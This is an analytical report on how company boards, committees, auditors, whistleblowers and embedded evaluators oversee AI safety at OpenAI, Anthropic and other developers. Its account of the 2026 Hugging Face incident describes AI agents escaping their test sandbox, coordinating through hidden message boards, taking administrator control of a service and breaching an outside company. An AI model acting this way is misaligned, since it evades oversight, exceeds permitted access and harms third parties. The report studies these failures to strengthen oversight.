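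The testimony shows that the committee has done more than receive briefings. But Kolter spoke of requests that management accepted, so it is unclear what would happen if management refused. The testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain does not identify the models or state when, why or for how long they were delayed. Some of the delays may have come before October 2025, and the committee's power to act alone was less clear then.

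The lack of pushback may mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to be worth contesting. A dispute over a valuable release would test that authority better, but no public record shows the SSC permanently forbidding such a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the published accounts do not attribute that decision to the committee.

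### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board, so they supervise a company they also direct. In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only exception. It also pointed out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two new members of both boards, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers, which could create conflicts of interest. The agreements require directors on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each. They also gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

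Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to meet this requirement. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the SSC, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, but he will take no part in its model evaluations or its work on OpenAI.

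In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees a meaningful risk that AI research done by AI will soon lead to an irreversible loss of human control. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify.

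Two of the committee's current members, Kolter and Christiano, do not vote on the company's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve on the committee and it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least one member who also votes on the company's board. OpenAI's mission-only rule reduces this conflict on paper, because it also applies to the company's directors when they decide safety questions, but they would still be aware of what a delay would cost.

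OpenAI's operating company has its own Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, so separate committees on different boards handle enterprise risk and safety risk. The theft of a model would concern both committees.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

According to KSL, the October 2026 filing named Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has experience of an industry where a regulator can block a product until its maker shows it is safe.

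Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Press coverage of the listing does not mention a published charter for the safety and risk committee, which would normally set out its powers. Nasdaq requires a written charter for an audit committee but not for a safety committee. Outsiders therefore know who sits on Anthropic's committee, but not whether its members can block any of the company's decisions.

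Anthropic's safety policy has given executives most of the decisions. In the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. They then shared the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before deployment. The directors had a right to approve changes to the policy, but only a right to be told about a particular release.

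Narasimhan and Liddell have some independence from the executives, because the trust appears to have appointed them both. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) inferred by elimination that it had also appointed Liddell.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board

The LTBT's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, which it can do because it holds a single Class T share. It should have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who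 joined on 21 October 2026, CNA reports. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trust has little direct say over Anthropic's decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Before the listing, the company's charter also required it to notify the trust before certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust has a direct veto in one narrow case, because Anthropic needs its approval for any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

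If Anthropic's executives ignored the trust's advice about a release, the trustees could not cancel the release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees also could not dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They would have to replace some of the directors, and the board could then overrule or dismiss him. The threat of this might persuade the executives to follow the advice, but carrying it out in the last days before a release would be difficult.

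The trust has not always had a working majority either. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave trust-appointed directors four of the seven seats. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and according to loops the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October. During those months, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided a vote that split the trust's appointees from the other directors.

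### The founders' vote and how it can override the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other votes through Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and in elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder still involved has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the original seven can decide how to vote the share. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders.

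Large investors have limited influence for the size of their stakes. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. This protects a cautious board from investors who want faster releases, but it also means investors could do little about a reckless one.

The trust's control over the board has also had limits since Anthropic created the trust in 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the original design, in which a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The designers intended this power as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company needed a firmer commitment.

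By October 2026, Anthropic's charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. Loops presumed that the failsafe was still in the unpublished trust agreement. The listing then added new classes of shares. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's prospectus says that employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters.

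If this is right, the people who can overrule the trust are those with the most to gain from the company's growth. Each co-founder's Class A shares, more than 240 million including some options, were worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Many employees also own shares, while the trustees own none. However, employees have been among the strongest public advocates of slowing AI down, and some joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, so they might side with the trust.

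Employees can overrule a board even without special shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic's arrangement would replace such a threat with a vote, which is more orderly and easier to repeat.

The trust's powers as a shareholder also make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which lets it opt out of some governance requirements, including having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Nominating committees often recommend who sits on a board's other committees, so an executive could have some influence over who oversees safety.

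Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors at each annual meeting. The trust's influence would grow because Founder LLC would no longer control the remaining seats.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The larger technology companies mostly add AI to the work of existing board committees, and none has disclosed a board committee that can stop a model on its own authority.

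Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee reviews major risks in areas ranging from finance and data security to human rights. A 2024 shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to the committee's charter failed. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

At Meta, the Audit and Risk Oversight Committee had this role as of 2025, while the company's AI framework assigns decisions about models to a leadership team. A regulator can strengthen a board committee. In its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Meta agreed to set up an independent privacy committee. Only a supermajority of the board can remove its members, and an outside assessor reports to them every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, so without such protection he could more easily arrange the removal of a director who opposed him. No regulator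 has required a similar committee for AI safety at Meta.

Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee reviews the company's responsible AI policies and gives guidance to the board and management, so its role is advisory. Under Microsoft's framework, designated senior executives manage AI risks.

SpaceX has been publicly traded since June 2026, so it must have an audit committee. The August 2025 framework of xAI, which SpaceX now owns, gives no board committee a clear role. Under the framework, xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are material and unjustifiable, which leaves the choice to whoever is in charge.

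The grades below are the highest that public documents and reports support. Those for Alphabet and Meta are inferred from the committees' general remits.

| Body | Authority over a release | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | To forbid | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Unknown | None reported |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | To advise; can also replace most directors | Appoints directors |
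| Alphabet: Audit and Compliance Committee | To be told | None reported |
| Meta: Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | To be told | None reported |
| Microsoft: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | To advise | None reported |
| SpaceX: no committee named for AI safety | None disclosed | None reported |

Even a committee with a veto depends on whoever can replace its members. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. OpenAI's arrangement is unusually strong in this respect because no shareholder elects the Foundation's directors. The Foundation's board could probably still change the committee's membership, though the attorneys general would likely object if it did so to get a model released.

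### What 12 published frameworks promise about boards

Stelling and colleagues graded board oversight in their December 2025 study of 12 safety frameworks. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, scored 10% or less.

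Anthropic did better on a separate question about oversight bodies outside the board, scoring 75% because of the trust. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten developers scored zero. Anthropic also had the highest overall score for risk governance of the 12, at 49%, compared with 35% for OpenAI. A developer can therefore score highest on risk governance overall while having little written down about its board.

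Despite the low scores, ten of the companies got at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But the researchers found that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion without enough challenge from the board.

The study graded what companies wrote in their documents rather than how their boards act. Naver scored 90% for stating that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, but that doesn't show that directors have ever rejected anything. OpenAI's score is based on a framework written before the restructuring that strengthened the committee. Microsoft scored poorly even though its board has a committee whose duties include responsible AI. Anthropic would presumably score higher now if its policy described the new safety and risk committee, even if the company still made decisions the same way.

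### How the EU code divides responsibility

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for more than most of these frameworks promised. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it assigns the work as follows:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
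| --- | --- |
| Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with specific duties for the managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
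| Checking that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside checks where appropriate |

This is close to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, with the board above the three lines. A company may organise itself differently, but it then has to show that its arrangement is suitable, which would otherwise be presumed.

The code requires the executive who monitors risk not to be responsible for research, which could be awkward for AI developers. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. Kaplan understands the models, which helps in judging their dangers, but someone with both jobs could not fill the code's monitoring role.

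The code's provisions on board committees are less demanding. Under them, a committee should oversee the process, but it need not have the power to delay or forbid a release. An audit committee that received regular reports could qualify, so Alphabet might comply without creating a new committee. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the parent organisation's board instead of the company's, but the code's allowance for other independent bodies probably covers it. Meta declined to sign the code, although the AI Act still applies to it.

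### Whether risk committees reduced losses at banks

Banks have had risk committees long enough for researchers to study their effects. The best-known evidence is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Four parts of the score measured the standing of the chief risk officer, including whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Two other parts measured whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had banking experience and whether the committee met often.

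Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is based on how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer may not be the reason the loans are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing banks with themselves over time, which accounts for lasting differences in culture. The comparison doesn't account for a change of attitude that leads a bank to strengthen its risk management and make safer loans in the same period.

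Later research is less encouraging about committees. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to set up board risk committees. René Stulz and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this is to be expected, because a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk that suits its shareholders, which for some banks will be more than before.

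The two findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of a bank's whole risk management system, with most of the weight on an executive, while Stulz and colleagues tested whether having a committee made a difference. A bank can fail even if it has a risk committee, and even if that committee meets often. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for most of that year, and it failed in March 2023. Before Lehman Brothers collapsed, its risk committee had met only twice a year.

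Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. Those directors may have understood that shareholders would keep the gains from risky lending while governments and creditors bore part of the losses.

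The evidence applies only partly to AI developers. Share prices and bad loans measure enterprise risk, so even the favourable results do not show that strong risk management protects outsiders. Banks can also learn from many thousands of loans, and government examiners can order changes if a bank's committee does not. AI developers release a few major models a year, and no regulator examines them in the same detail.

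Stulz's argument implies that if a developer's directors answer mainly to shareholders, an effective committee would aim for the level of risk that suits shareholders, which could be far too high for the public. The SSC might be better for the public because it serves OpenAI's mission, but bank studies offer little evidence on committees with that kind of duty.

The evidence from banking is stronger for a powerful risk executive than for a committee. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Among the 12 AI companies, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

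## How directors find out about safety problems

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, but its members need someone to tell them when there is a reason to. Directors usually hear about problems from managers, often the same managers who are responsible for those problems.

Directors also have little time to look for safety problems themselves. American directors typically report spending about 250 hours a year on each board. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Reading one a minute would take about 1,170 hours, more than four directors together would typically spend on all of the company's business in a year. Directors therefore need someone to summarise the material for them, and that person may have made the decisions the summary describes.

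Boards can use several channels to reduce this dependence:

- Briefings before release, in which managers tell a committee what their tests of a new model found.
- Reports of broken rules, which a company's policy sends to directors.
- Internal audit, whose staff check whether the company's controls work.
- Outside evaluators, who examine models or safety practices and report what they find.
- Whistleblowing, in which an employee goes around the usual chain of command.

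### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 over what he had told them and left out. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

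Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives two examples from OpenAI. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The directors heard nothing about the test during a six-hour meeting, and learned of it only because an employee stopped one of them in the corridor afterwards.

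Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Toner in *The Economist*, pointing out that ChatGPT ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer about how dangerous the launch was, but it doesn't explain why directors learned about it on Twitter.

Much of the evidence against Altman came from executives who bypassed him. Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors but not to Altman. He admitted relying on second-hand accounts without checking them. The directors had no staff of their own to investigate these serious allegations.

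The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also noted that they had dismissed him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

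WilmerHale's finding is compatible with Toner's complaint. Even when a company's products are safe, its directors don't know that if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety processes.

Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Zico Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Its directors therefore appear to have relied on the company's employees for information for more than two years after the dismissal.

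### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face case, the warnings seem to have stopped well below the chief executive. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including a research model that it never intended to release. It meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. This account draws on a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

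| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew and what they decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal service | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the agents' message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
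| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker and resumed the tests | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or what it meant |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised |
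| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Staff began stopping the tests, linked their agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach | The public learned of it |

Two groups of staff had seen the message board before the service crashed, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know it existed. Since the news had not reached leaders even one or two levels up, it was unlikely to reach a committee of part-time directors.

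OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its other document says they "should have". OpenAI admits a failure only in the second wording, so a director would want to know which one management believes.

OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. But the alert would have gone to engineers, and whether directors heard about it would still have depended on how those engineers described it.

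### How an engineering fault stays below the board

Most of the early events fitted a familiar category. A crashed service is a reliability problem, and a flaw in a supplier's software is a security problem. An agent that looks up answers online is cheating on a test, which researchers see constantly. Staff handled the crash and the flaw competently by those standards, restoring the service, blocking the route the agents had used and telling the supplier.

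The repair also cleared the message board, the most visible sign that the agents were working together, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. The engineers had fixed a software fault, but the models still had the tendencies that had led them to exploit it.

Suppose OpenAI's managers had sent the board a list of incidents on 7 July. One entry might have read, "Internal service down on 4 July after heavy use by agents. Repaired." Another version of the same entry might have read, "Models under test took control of an internal system. A team saw related behaviour in May. Tests restart today." Both would be accurate, but only the second would give a director something to ask about. An engineer who didn't know about the events in May could honestly have written the first.

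Directors need a reporting rule based on what the model did rather than on the harm that resulted. For example, a company could report every case in which a model crosses a boundary its developers set, even if nobody outside the company was hurt. This would catch near misses, but it would also send directors many trivial cases. Someone would have to group them, and that person could hide a pattern in the process.

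How OpenAI classified an incident continued to affect what it disclosed. In another incident, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through its usual security process and disclosed it promptly, but regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented. The company said it had since begun to see misalignment cause new kinds of real-world harm.

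In September OpenAI was preparing a framework for reporting such incidents publicly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws did not cover these incidents and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

OpenAI is also changing its internal rules. In its technical report, the company promises triggers for escalating a model's misbehaviour according to severity, and clearer rules on which teams respond and who may stop or restart the work. These changes directly address the failures of May and June, but the published list does not include a point at which staff must tell the directors.

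### What the SSC is known to have done

When OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, it announced a review by the company and outside advisers "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It is not publicly known whether the committee played any part before then.

The committee's usual briefings might not have helped, because they cover major releases and OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. A committee that hears about models only shortly before release will miss dangers that arise in training and testing.

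After the breach, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. They produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes most of the agents' attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June and the week after 13 July, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its models had done. The reviewers studied how the agents behaved, so the public account of what the staff did comes mainly from OpenAI.

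OpenAI's first report on its mission could fill some of the gaps. The restructuring agreements require the company to publish one at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how and when the SSC learned of each incident. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than a year after the restructuring.

A court case may provide the answers first. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the 80 incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. If the count is right, it would be useful to know how many the SSC heard about before the public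 did.

### Whether the SSC needs its own staff

*Not For Private Gain* argues that a few part-time directors cannot oversee OpenAI's safety decisions without help. The nonprofit has hired people to make grants and run its operations, but the paper found no public evidence that it employs anyone to support safety oversight. The paper rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with a promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The contract setting out this support is not public, so the directors may have help that outsiders don't know about.

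The closest OpenAI has come to a reply is the May 2026 testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

This is a reasonable answer about research, since the SSC doesn't need a second laboratory and the people who understand OpenAI's models best work at the company. But the critics want staff who can check the company's work. If the committee borrows employees from the company, they will have to find fault with colleagues and managers they will later return to.

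An ordinary audit committee has few or no staff, but it manages because an internal auditor and an outside accounting firm both report to it. A small office, with perhaps three people who could read incident logs and interview engineers, might do the same job for the SSC. On 27 June, such an office could have asked why a test should continue when its agents were communicating without permission. To learn of the alert, it would have needed direct access to the records rather than a monthly summary.

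OpenAI also strengthened the committee by adding Paul Christiano in September. He has the technical knowledge to question a summary and spot what is missing from it. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 page by critics of the company, suggests that his appointment looked more like public relations than planned governance. Even if that is true, he can still ask good questions, though he works part-time.

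### Reports of broken rules at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to ensure that its directors hear some bad news without having to ask for it. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The company investigates, and the officer regularly informs the board about substantial cases and overall trends. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, it can go directly to one or more directors. The policy also promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports.

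The officer decides which cases are substantial, so an executive still selects what the directors see. The direct route covers complaints about that officer, but the policy does not guarantee it for complaints about others, such as the chief executive. A fuller version would let directors see every report, along with the officer's judgement of whether it is substantial.

This channel also works only for events that break a rule. The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 were mostly procedural, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. A board benefits from knowing that staff report even small lapses. But agents that leave each other notes may not breach any provision of a safety policy, because the people who wrote it never imagined that agents would do this. The board could therefore receive careful reports of missed deadlines without hearing about the most worrying events.

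### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett first argued in 2023 that AI developers need internal auditors. He says auditors could find risk-management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company handles them, and receive reports from employees who don't want to go to a manager. Research on other companies links internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

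The main objection is that auditors lack technical skill. Someone trained to check invoices may not know how to judge a test of a model's hacking ability. Schuett concedes that auditors' ability matters, and studies of computer system audits have found that auditors' technical competence affects the quality of their work.

Many important failures are not technical, so an auditor can find them without specialist knowledge. Before the Hugging Face incident, an auditor could have found the gap in monitoring by comparing a list of all tests involving powerful models with a list of those the monitoring system covered. An auditor could also take 20 closed alerts and check how far up the company each one went. For harder questions, such as whether the monitors detect deception, the audit team could hire a specialist.

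Speed is a bigger problem for auditors. About six weeks passed between the first signs that staff noticed and the restart of the tests on 7 July. Auditors usually examine a process once a year or less, so they would probably have found the broken reporting line only if they had happened to look at it earlier. They can check that a reporting channel works, but urgent warnings have to go through the channel.

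There is little public evidence that AI developers have followed Schuett's advice. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but it is unclear how much they examine AI safety. Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed the main procedures in its safety policy, and more frequent internal checks. That outside review would not judge whether the company's decisions were wise. Since then, developers have put more effort into bringing in outside evaluators than into building audit teams.

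### Employees who go around their managers

In 2023 an employee stopped OpenAI's directors in a corridor and told them about a safety problem that had not come up in a six-hour meeting. Companies have since created more formal ways for employees to raise concerns. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review. In May 2024 it also stopped pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, after journalists revealed that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

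California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process for reporting dangers anonymously. They must share the reports and their responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report. This gives directors a legal right to information that managers might prefer to keep from them.

The right covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must be reporting either a violation of the law or a specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic danger. An engineer who kept an internal service running and noticed odd messages in May 2026 might have met neither condition. A report made on 27 June might also not have reached the directors until September, long after the breach.

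Employees will use these channels only if they feel safe doing so. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

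The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

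OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not published details, saying that employment matters are private.

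Outsiders can't settle this. Companies have secrets to protect, and someone can care about safety and still mishandle a document. One fear raised in the letter has not come true, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, and they have little more evidence than the public.

The SSC has a reason to look into the matter whichever side is right, because much of what it learns comes from staff like these. It could read the investigation's findings in private and tell employees whether it agrees with the conclusions. Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. That would help even if all three dismissals were justified, because people who don't know what is allowed will tend to avoid even work that is permitted.

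### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors or evaluators. Working inside the company addresses a weakness of earlier outside tests, in which evaluators typically had only brief access to a finished model and learned little about how the company had trained it or what had gone wrong along the way.

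Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access to evidence the public can't see, and that the team would publish its own risk assessments. The company argues that it can't show the public everything because some information would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, which is far better than most directors could hope to understand them.

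OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

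In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. He argues that the agreements do not give evaluators the access an employee has. OpenAI gives each group the access its study needs, so evaluators could miss problems they were not looking for. The agents in the Hugging Face incident learned some of their habits in the training of research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so an evaluator confined to the largest training run might never have seen those habits.

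The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what they may publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should do this job. METR is a nonprofit, so it has less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but it could still lose its access.

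A board could reduce both problems by hiring the evaluators itself. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee appoints and pays the outside accountants and settles their disagreements with managers. A safety committee with its own budget could hire evaluators on the same terms, hear their findings before managers edited them, and choose which weeks of an incident the evaluators examine.
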